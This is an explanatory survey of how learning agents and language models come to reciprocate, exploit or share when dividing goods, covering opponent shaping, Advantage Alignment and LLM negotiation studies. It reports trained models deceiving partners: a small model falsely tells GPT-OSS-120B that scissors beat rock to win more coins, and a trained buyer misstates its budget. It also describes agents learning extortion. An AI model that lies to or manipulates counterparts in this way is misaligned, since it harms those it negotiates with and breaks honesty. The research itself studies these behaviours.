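A reciprocating agent stops cooperating when its partner stops, while a guilty agent keeps cooperating even with selfish partners. An agent can reciprocate even if it cares only about its own payoff. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents would both earn more by reciprocating than by defecting, but ordinary reinforcement learning rarely leads them to do so.

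### Why naive learners defect

With the payoffs given earlier (2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), cooperating always costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2. The agent gets something back only if the partner responds. Suppose the partner looks only at the last move, and let d be how much more likely it is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating now then brings an extra 2d points on average in the next round, so it pays when

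$$2\gamma d > 1$$

Cooperation yields a higher return than defection against tit-for-tat, where d is 1, if the discount factor γ is above one half. It never does against a partner that moves at random, where d is 0.

Untrained agents move more or less at random, so both soon learn to defect. Either could escape mutual defection by raising its own d, which would give its partner a reason to cooperate. But an agent gives up a point each time it answers cooperation with cooperation, and it benefits only once its partner has learned from this. A naive learner doesn't account for that benefit because it treats its partner's behaviour as fixed.

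Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of naive learners with γ = 0.96. The agents averaged 1.02 points per round, barely more than permanent defection pays. (Their payoffs are all 3 points lower than the ones used here, which leaves the game unchanged.)

The Q-learners in the ultimatum game had an easier task, since equal division was already an equilibrium of a single round. Mutual cooperation is not a single-round equilibrium, so agents must keep giving up a point to sustain it. Even so, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, cite work by Bertrand and others in which Q-learners that began with optimistic estimates learned to cooperate by repeating moves that had gone well and changing those that had not.

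### Switching between two policies

One early remedy was to build reciprocity into the agents by hand. In most games this takes more than copying the partner's last move, because cooperating takes a long sequence of actions. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses a game called Coins, in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

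Approximate Markov tit-for-tat begins by training two policies in self-play. Agents rewarded for the sum of both scores learn to take only their own colour, and agents rewarded for their own score learn to grab everything. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much its partner has gained by departing from it. To estimate each gain, it simulates the rest of the game twice, once from the partner's actual move and once from the cooperative move. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner gains 1 point from one defection and loses 1 in each round of mutual defection, so two rounds of punishment would be enough.

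| Strategy in Coins | Score against itself | Change in score against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Selfish forever after any unexpected move | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only approximate tit-for-tat made cooperation the better choice for its partner. The strategy in the last row fails because it treats any difference as defection, and two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner against each of the first three strategies. It learned to cooperate only with approximate tit-for-tat, and both players then earned more.

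The designer still has to decide what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as reaching the largest total number of points, and they assume that every way of reaching that total divides the points in the same way. If the divisions differ, the agents have to bargain over which one to use, and the method doesn't solve that problem.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, moved away from hand-built switching by using agents that learned to reciprocate while they played. These agents led selfish co-players to cooperate more in two-player and five-player games.

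### Learning through the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues wanted reciprocity to follow from self-interest. Their method, LOLA, was the first to use what researchers now call opponent shaping, which means training an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what others learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine each player's policy, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁, with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁ as it will be after the partner's next learning step, which gives the update

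$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$$

where δ and η are the two players' step sizes. The middle term is the naive update. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy affect the agent's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changes in the agent's policy would redirect the partner's learning.

In the condition for cooperation, the partner's net gain from cooperating once more is 2γd − 1, where d now describes how strongly the agent responds. With γ = 0.96, raising d by 0.1 increases that gain by about 0.19, so the partner learns to cooperate a little more. The agent earns 2 points each time the partner cooperates. The last term credits the agent for this effect, so the agent learns to reciprocate.

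Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points per round, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged 1.72 and the naive learner 1.46. Both scored higher than naive learners paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

The last term takes a lot of computation because it requires a derivative for every pair of parameters, one from each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can consist of five probabilities, which gives 25 pairs, but two networks with a million parameters each give a trillion. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, consider this quadratic growth impractical for language models. Estimates of these derivatives from sampled play are also very noisy. The basic method also requires the partner's parameters. In a version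 of Coins, LOLA agents that had access to them took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that had to estimate them from behaviour.

LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. It proposes a consistent version of LOLA. Other successors make the updates more stable. *LOQA* (2024) drops the imagined learning step. It assumes that a partner is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, and shapes the partner by changing those values.

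### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues simplified this idea into a small change to the ordinary policy-gradient update. An action's advantage is the difference between the total reward expected after it and the average for that situation. Policy-gradient methods make actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t with

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

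Here A¹ is the agent's own advantage and A² is its partner's. The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for the agent, with older steps counting less. A²_t measures how much the current step helps the partner. The weight β comes from an assumption about how sharply the partner favours high-value actions, but in practice the designer sets it.

Take two steps, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. In the first, the partner is generous and the agent's advantage is 2. In the second, the agent makes a concession that costs it 0.5 and helps its partner by 1. The modified advantage is

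$$-0.5 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 2) \times 1 = 1.12$$

so the agent becomes more likely to make this concession, although a naive learner would become less likely to. If the partner had been greedy and the agent's first advantage had been −2, the result would be −0.5 − 1.62 = −2.12, and the agent would learn to avoid the concession even more strongly than a naive learner. The added term has four cases.

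| | Action helps the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has done well** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Agent has done badly** | Less likely | More likely |

The partner then gets better treatment when it treats the agent well, so a partner that maximises its own reward will learn to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way play something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, because all the actions an agent uses there do equally well. Agents therefore stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, whether it is a good one or mutual defection.

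With more than two players, the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of the other players' current advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies this version to investment policy. The formula has no term for which player caused the agent's good or bad results, so agents can target rewards and punishments only through what they remember of each other.

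The weight β can change the kind of sharing that emerges. Duque and colleagues trained seven agents on a game like the apple harvest of Perolat and colleagues and examined the best of ten runs for each weight. With β = 0.5, agents ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, each guarded a bush and drove others off with the beam. With β = 2, they moved along regular routes and left some apples on every bush. The group earned most with β = 2, but greedy outsiders could exploit it. When two of these outsiders joined five trained agents, the bush guards trained with β = 1 did best.

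### Dividing goods that the players value differently

When agents divide goods, claiming too much corresponds to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values, from 0 to 10 per item. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted, and both got nothing if time ran out. With a fixed limit of ten turns, one agent learned to wait until the end and make a lopsided offer, as in the ultimatum game. Cao and colleagues therefore varied the limit at random between 4 and 10 turns.

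Selfish agents that could see each other's proposals learned to compromise. In one game, they divided 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry, worth 8, 7 and 1 points each to agent A and 8, 3 and 2 to agent B. B first asked for 4 peppers and 2 cherries, then gave up a cherry. A ended with 37 points and B with 35, a combined 72 out of a possible 77.

Cao and colleagues also trained prosocial agents, rewarded for the sum of both agents' scores, and let some agents exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. The table shows the joint score as a fraction of the highest possible joint score.

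| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Prosocial agents used the symbols to report what they valued. Selfish agents sent almost the same symbol every time, and when they couldn't see proposals, one of them took everything. But the prosocial agents were easy to exploit. A selfish agent that trained in a half-prosocial community and could recognise its members got almost everything it valued from the prosocial ones. None of these agents remembered earlier games, so they couldn't reciprocate across games.

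Duque and colleagues changed the game to make reciprocity possible. The agents know each other's values, play many rounds and make their proposals simultaneously. For each item, an agent names a number p from 0 to 5, and its share is

$$\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{\max(5,\; p_{\text{own}} + p_{\text{partner}})}$$

If the proposals for an item add up to 5 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise the rule divides the item in proportion to the proposals. Suppose there are two items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. An agent can propose 5 for its favourite and 0 for the other, or 5 for both.

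| | Partner claims its favourite | Partner claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim own favourite** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| **Claim everything** | 5.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

Claiming everything always earns an agent half a point more and lowers the partner's score by 2.5. If both do it, each gets half of each item, worth only 3 points in total. In the demand game, two greedy claims leave both agents with nothing, which deters greed. Here contested items are split instead, so only the partner's later behaviour can make greed unprofitable.

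That should be fairly easy, since restraint lowers an agent's own reward by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 2.5. By the same reasoning as before, restraint is worthwhile whenever γd exceeds 0.2, whereas the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.5. Standard policy-gradient agents still learned to bid high for everything. Agents trained on the sum of rewards did well together, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents began greedily, became more restrained over the game and did not let a permanently greedy partner exploit them. Training was unstable, though, and Duque and colleagues selected the point in training where the agents' reward was highest. The method can evidently learn reciprocal division in this game, but it doesn't reliably maintain it. Piche and colleagues have since used Advantage Alignment to train language models on similar games.

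### Taking turns

Agents can also reciprocate by taking turns giving way. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied households that all want to run appliances at the same time, which raises the price of electricity. In their simplest game, two households each lose 1 to congestion if both use the preferred time. If one moves to another time, it loses 1 + p from the inconvenience and the other loses nothing. If both move, each loses 2 + p. When p is between 0 and 1, the total loss is lowest if exactly one household moves, but in a single round neither wants to move.

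In the repeated game, two households playing tit-for-tat each copy the other's last choice. If both start at the preferred time, they stay there forever. If only one does, they swap every round and so take turns at the preferred time.

The household that gives way first is worse off because its costs come earlier. Its average discounted cost per round is (1 + p)/(1 + γ), which is below the congestion cost of 1 only if p is less than γ. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.51, its average cost is 0.993 and the other household's is 0.507. Raising γ to 0.95 changes these to 0.77 and 0.73.

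Perera and colleagues ran the replicator equation for two populations from 1,000 random starting points. At γ = 0.51, turn-taking was an equilibrium, but most runs ended with everyone using the preferred time. At γ = 0.95, turn-taking had a larger basin of attraction. The cost calculation suggests that turn-taking is less likely to emerge among impatient households because they gain less than 1 per cent from going first, and so have little incentive to take that role.

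Agents then received a bonus for giving up a cheaper schedule when both their own costs and everyone's costs were below average. An agent could work this out from prices and total demand, without knowing who else was taking part. With the bonus, the populations learned to take turns even at γ = 0.51, and each was equally likely to go first. Even when only one population had the bonus, both paid less than when neither had it. At low values of γ, the population without the bonus gained more, because agents with it were more likely to give way first.

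### Recognising a partner during play

LOLA and Advantage Alignment make assumptions about how a partner learns or chooses. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, avoided these assumptions by giving agents a memory that spans many games with the same partner. An agent can then see its partner's behaviour change in response to its own, without knowing the partner's parameters or learning rule. These agents extorted naive learners, but learned to cooperate in groups that mixed naive learners with agents like themselves.

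An extortionate agent might answer cooperation with cooperation 60 per cent of the time and always answer defection with defection. A partner that always cooperates then earns 1.2 points per round, slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the agent earns 2.4. A partner that simply adapts to the agent, and is patient enough, will therefore learn to cooperate and accept the smaller share.

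*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can come to cooperate through this kind of extortion, even without a separate group of naive learners. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They had to work out whom they were facing from the moves alone.

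Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages. Agents trained only on the fixed strategies learned to identify each one within a game and choose the response that earned the most. A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it. When two extorters were trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. This may be because cooperating with an extorter still brings a small net gain, about 0.15 points against the 60 per cent strategy (d = 0.6, γ = 0.96), which gives each extorter a reason to become more cooperative.

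Agents learned to cooperate only when they were uncertain about their partner. When Weis and colleagues told agents whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learner, the agents ended up in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so the partner can't influence it by rewarding or punishing its moves.

These results come from a game in which mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff. In a bargaining problem, two extorters might each hold out for a different division, and the experiment does not show that they would settle on equal shares.

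### Shaping a partner that doesn't shape back

Whether shaping produces reciprocity or exploitation depends largely on the partner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of a small language model. One was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so its training rewarded it for changes in the naive learner's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive copies ended in mutual defection, whereas the shaper steered its partner into play that it could exploit. In games where the players' interests were closer, the same method improved results for both, even though the shaper was still pursuing only its own reward.

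Another objection is that both methods depend on knowing the partner's rewards. In practice, an Advantage Alignment agent needs them to estimate its partner's advantages when calculating A²_t, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs them to judge how much a partner has gained by defecting. A developer who trains both agents has this information, but a business rival would have little reason to share it and might misreport it.

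Piche and colleagues point out that the agents need their partners' rewards only during training. The finished policy acts on what it observes, so a developer can train it against copies of itself and then use it with strangers. Agents trained to maximize their total reward don't retaliate when a stranger exploits them, so a developer has reason not to simply reward the total, even when it controls both agents in training. A policy trained against its own copies may still differ from a stranger's policy in what counts as a fair share. Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues train agents without using their partners' rewards, but those agents need practice against partners that behave in different ways.

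## What do language models learn when trained to divide goods with each other?

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour, so whatever they learned about sharing came from the game. A language model starts with habits, because it has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text (pretraining) and its developer has then trained it to be a helpful assistant (post-training). Seeing what reward training adds therefore requires knowing how these models divide things without it.

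### Habits from earlier training

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, close to the human average, and asked for only 32 to 41 per cent in the demand game. Two players who both demand that little always get what they ask for, but they leave 18 to 36 per cent of the pie unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

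The models differed much more in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of 10, then never in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A model's cooperation rate did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining.

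Researchers disagree about where these habits come from. Affonso attributes the models' similar skill in competitive games to pretraining, and their different levels of cooperation to each developer's post-training. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and others that traces fairness in bargaining to pretraining instead. Affonso's comparison can't settle this. A direct test would have the same model play before and after post-training. Cooperation also varied greatly among models from the same developer, falling from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in its GPT-5 Nano, and rising from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in its Gemini 3 Flash.

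### Many agreements, few good ones

Real negotiations usually involve more than price. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark in which models negotiate purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The buyer and seller have to agree on a price and on other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length, and neither knows how much the other values them.

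The price only moves money between buyer and seller, but the other contract terms can create value. If fast delivery is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the seller $3, including it adds $5 for the two to share. Liu, Gu and colleagues divide each side's gain by the largest total gain that any contract could produce, so a deal that reaches this total and splits it equally gives each side 0.5.

The table shows averages over 160 tasks, in which the same model played all buyers and sellers. Failed negotiations and deals that left one side worse off count as zero. The last column is the total minus the worse-off side's gain.

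| Model | Ran out of time | Total gain | Worse-off side | Better-off side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The models nearly always reached a deal, but the better-off side gained at least twice as much as the other. The deals missed 33 to 43 per cent of the possible gain on average.

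Liu, Gu and colleagues call a deal fair and efficient if it comes within 0.05 of the largest possible total and the product of the two gains is at least 0.20. This standard is lenient, since a fully efficient deal as unequal as 72 to 28 passes. No model met it in more than 8.9 per cent of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of efficient agreements, at 21.2 per cent, but only 8.5 per cent of its agreements were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5 and 8.1 per cent.

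These results don't show that the models prefer unequal deals. The buyer's instructions were to look for a good deal, the seller's were to maximise profit "while being reasonable", and neither side could see what the other gained. To aim for an equal split, a model would first have had to work out what the other side valued.

Being accommodating doesn't necessarily help close a deal either. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models. The model that captured the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals opened with an extreme price and then made measured concessions. The buyer that conceded most readily came last on both counts.

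### Giving a model an ethical stance

A developer could try to make divisions fairer by giving a model explicit principles. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested this with two older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Two agents spent three rounds debating how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent could consult texts on an ethical theory. Its partner had either no special instructions or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need.

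When the first agent followed Rawls, its final proposal met 67 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs on average, compared with 37 per cent for its ordinary partner's proposal. Against a biased partner, the figures were 59 per cent for the Rawlsian agent and 6 per cent for the partner. Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce fairer allocations than either agent would reach alone, but these scores rate each agent's final proposal separately, and the proposals remained far apart after the debate.

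Stating a principle did not reliably produce the matching allocation either. Agents given utilitarian texts scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure chosen for utilitarianism, while agents told to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients scored 5.54. The scoring also counts a need as met if a patient receives any amount of the resource, so an agent could score well by giving everyone a token amount.

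### Three games for training

Piche and colleagues trained models directly on the rewards from dividing goods with each other. They used small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and three games of ten rounds each.

The first was the prisoner's dilemma. They removed its name and called the moves A and B, so that a model couldn't just repeat what it had read about the game.

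In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 per piece to each agent, and both agents know all the values. The agents value at least one kind differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. Contested items are split in proportion to the claims, as in the negotiation game of Duque and colleagues.

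Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each hat is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, each book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and each ball is worth 10 to both. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they split the balls equally, each earns 100 + 50 = 150. If both claim everything, each gets five of every item and earns 50 + 5 + 50 = 105. Cooperation therefore gives both players equal payoffs in every round.

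The third game, Trust-and-Split, has only ten coins. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time, under the same division rule as before. Both agents see both hands and both claims before the next round, so each can tell whether its partner lied.

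The two agents earn the most together when the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That agent then earns 100 and the other earns nothing, while an equal split of the coins would give them 50 and 5. Since each agent expects to win half of the hands, it would average 50 per round in the first case and 27.5 in the second. Two agents that always claim everything also end up with five coins each, so in this game splitting the coins equally every round earns the same as mutual greed. Agents that cooperate can expect equal earnings only over many rounds, and chance can still leave them unequal. If the hands were independent, only about a quarter of ten-round games would give each agent exactly five winning hands.

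### Ordinary training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues first trained each model against itself as a naive learner. Their policy-gradient method compared the reward from each game with the average from other games that began with the same random draw.

Every model tested ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with rewards above the greedy level and lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and rose only to the greedy level. The agents in Split No-Comm learned to claim everything, including items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

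The agents would have lost very little by showing restraint. An agent with the losing hand gives up 5 points by claiming nothing against a greedy partner, while the partner gains 50. If the partner later returned the favour even one time in five, the agent would come out ahead unless it heavily discounted future rewards. But a partner that always claims everything never returns the favour, so naive learners get stuck here as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

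Lying would not have helped these agents either, since their partners ignored the messages when claiming coins.

A simple alternative is to reward each agent for the sum of both payoffs. Agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but against greedy agents they earned only 17.5 per round, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. They would have averaged at least 25 if they had claimed all the coins whenever they had the winning hand, so they must have claimed too little even in some rounds where the coins were worth more to them.

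### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which teaches an agent to treat its partner well after good results and badly after poor ones. They did eight runs per game. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are the agents trained on summed rewards. In Split No-Comm, they follow a fixed rule that gives each item to whichever agent values it more and splits items both value equally. The 127.5 is calculated from the game's rules.

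| Pairing | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 each | 127.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 and 50.6 | 68.3 and 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 and 37.1 | 134 and 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 and 30.0 | 82.0 and 86.5 |

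The Advantage Alignment agents earned much more with each other than greedy agents did, and lost little against greedy partners. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent retaliated after its partner made a greedy claim and cooperated again once the partner did. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

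The averages mix successful runs with failed ones, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to full cooperation.

The failed runs may also explain why the agents appear to exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the two failed agents did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents, earning 50.6 to their partners' 17.5, then the six successful agents earned about 43 and their partners about 44. In that case, the successful agents didn't exploit cooperators.

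In Split No-Comm, the same correction leaves the successful agents with about 131 and their partners with 114. Equal cooperation would give each side 127.5, so even the successful agents seem to have taken advantage of their partners. They may have done this by claiming all of an item that both sides value equally. A cooperator asks for only half of it, so the division rule gives the greedier agent two thirds. An agent that did this while otherwise cooperating would earn about 137, and its partner 118. When two such agents meet, they divide the item equally and lose nothing, so training against copies of themselves gives them no reason to ask for less.

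Other parts of the method mattered too. The agents played about half of their training games against older versions of themselves. Without those older versions, average rewards in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, the level greedy agents reach. In Trust-and-Split, rewards fell from 41 to 27 when the method stopped comparing games with the same random draw. With these parts but without the Advantage Alignment term, every run produced greedy agents.

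The method may not transfer easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings to train Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps and the model began producing malformed output. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work there. But the successful results all come from one model family playing two-player games.

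### Talking a partner out of its share

Piche and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was set to low reasoning effort and did not learn. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

The small model sometimes did this by misstating the rules. If it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would tell its partner that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to itself and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. It used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 Nano, also at low effort, led to similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

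Unlike the greedy pairs trained together, these agents had a reason to deceive their partner, because its claims depended on what they said. A false statement earned the same reward as a true one if it led to the same claim.

Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent in the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. Because the fixed agent retaliated against greedy claims, the new agent couldn't gain by exploiting it and learned to cooperate. The new agent had the chance to learn from this retaliation, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B met an Advantage Alignment agent without further training.

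### Harder and softer bargainers

The conflict between maximising reward and dividing goods equally appeared in early work on negotiating in natural language. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced Deal or No Deal, a dataset of written negotiations over small collections of items. They trained neural networks first to imitate the dialogues and then to maximise their own reward. According to Singh, results were roughly symmetrical between the two sides after imitation training, but not after reward training. Chawla and others later got nearly equal results from self-interested agents by changing how they were trained, so selfish rewards do not always lead to unequal shares.

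In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a fixed seller that could not sell below cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the possible gain. With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, for example, a price of $34 gives a reward of (50 − 34) / 20 = 0.8. A negotiation that ends without a deal gives a reward of zero.

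Before training, the model tended to open with an offer close to its full budget. In the first 12 training iterations, it learned to make very low opening offers, and by iteration 20 it often failed to reach a deal. It then raised its offers somewhat and closed more deals. From about iteration 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but by then it had learned to keep the seller negotiating, and about 90 per cent of negotiations still succeeded. The risk of earning nothing limited its demands, as in the demand game, until it found ways to ask for more without losing the deal.

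On products it had not seen, the trained buyer took 84 per cent of the gain in completed deals, up from 24 per cent before training. GPT-5.4 took 44 per cent from the same seller, much closer to an equal split. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but said it could go no higher than $30, and got the product for $30. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found a similar shift in language after reward training on a price-bargaining game, with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appearing in 13.3 per cent of the model's messages.

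Reward training can also make a model more willing to concede. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reward training against a fixed opponent then recovered the lost deals, but the models gave up some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

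*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the joint result instead. A 14-billion-parameter model played against a frozen copy of itself, and the two had opposing priorities, such as low cost and high quality. Another model scored the solution they agreed on, and failure to agree earned zero. The trained model became considerably better at resolving conflicts. However, both sides were told to look for a solution that served a shared goal and took account of the other's aims, so the model got no practice against a partner that pursued only its own gain. Agents trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split also lacked this practice, and greedy partners exploited them.

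### Would stronger models do better?

Today's leading models are far stronger than the ones in these training experiments. The false claim about scissors would probably not fool a model that reasons at length, since checking it takes one step. But better reasoning does not remove the incentive to be greedy. In Trust-and-Split, a learner whose partner never changes its behaviour always earns more by claiming more coins, and a more capable learner may learn this sooner.

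General ability seems to protect a model only partly from a specialised bargainer. The buyer trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues earned an average reward of 0.77 against the seller it had trained against, and 0.41 when GPT-5.4 replaced that seller. That was still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer from the same seller.

Stronger models might avoid greedy play if they already reciprocate when training begins. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 88 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after it defected. Under the condition derived earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a learner facing such a partner does better by cooperating if its discount factor is above about 0.57, at least until the last round. But if the reciprocating model is also learning, training could weaken its tendency to reciprocate. The small models that Piche and colleagues trained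 on the prisoner's dilemma began by cooperating more than greedy agents do, but lost that cooperation. None of these studies tested whether a model that starts out reciprocating as strongly as Claude Opus 4.6 would keep doing so.

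## Does a division norm survive a partner that was trained separately?

Nearly all the learning agents described so far played with the partners they had trained with, or with copies of themselves. If two companies built negotiating agents independently, each agent would learn its own standard for an acceptable division, and the two standards might not match. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this situation with small reinforcement learners in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021).

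### Four ways to rank the same outcomes

Their simplest example is a version of the battle of the sexes in which each player chooses B or S.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are efficient equilibria, but player 1 prefers (4, 1) and player 2 prefers (2, 2), so the game is a bargaining problem. It is asymmetric because no outcome pays player 1 1 and player 2 4. The players could also toss a coin that both can see and choose B on heads and S on tails, which would give player 1 an average of 3 and player 2 an average of 1.5.

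Which of these options is best depends on which of four well-known welfare functions is used. Let v₁ and v₂ be the players' expected payoffs, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if they fail to agree, which are zero here.

| Welfare function | What it measures | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | v₁ + v₂ | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
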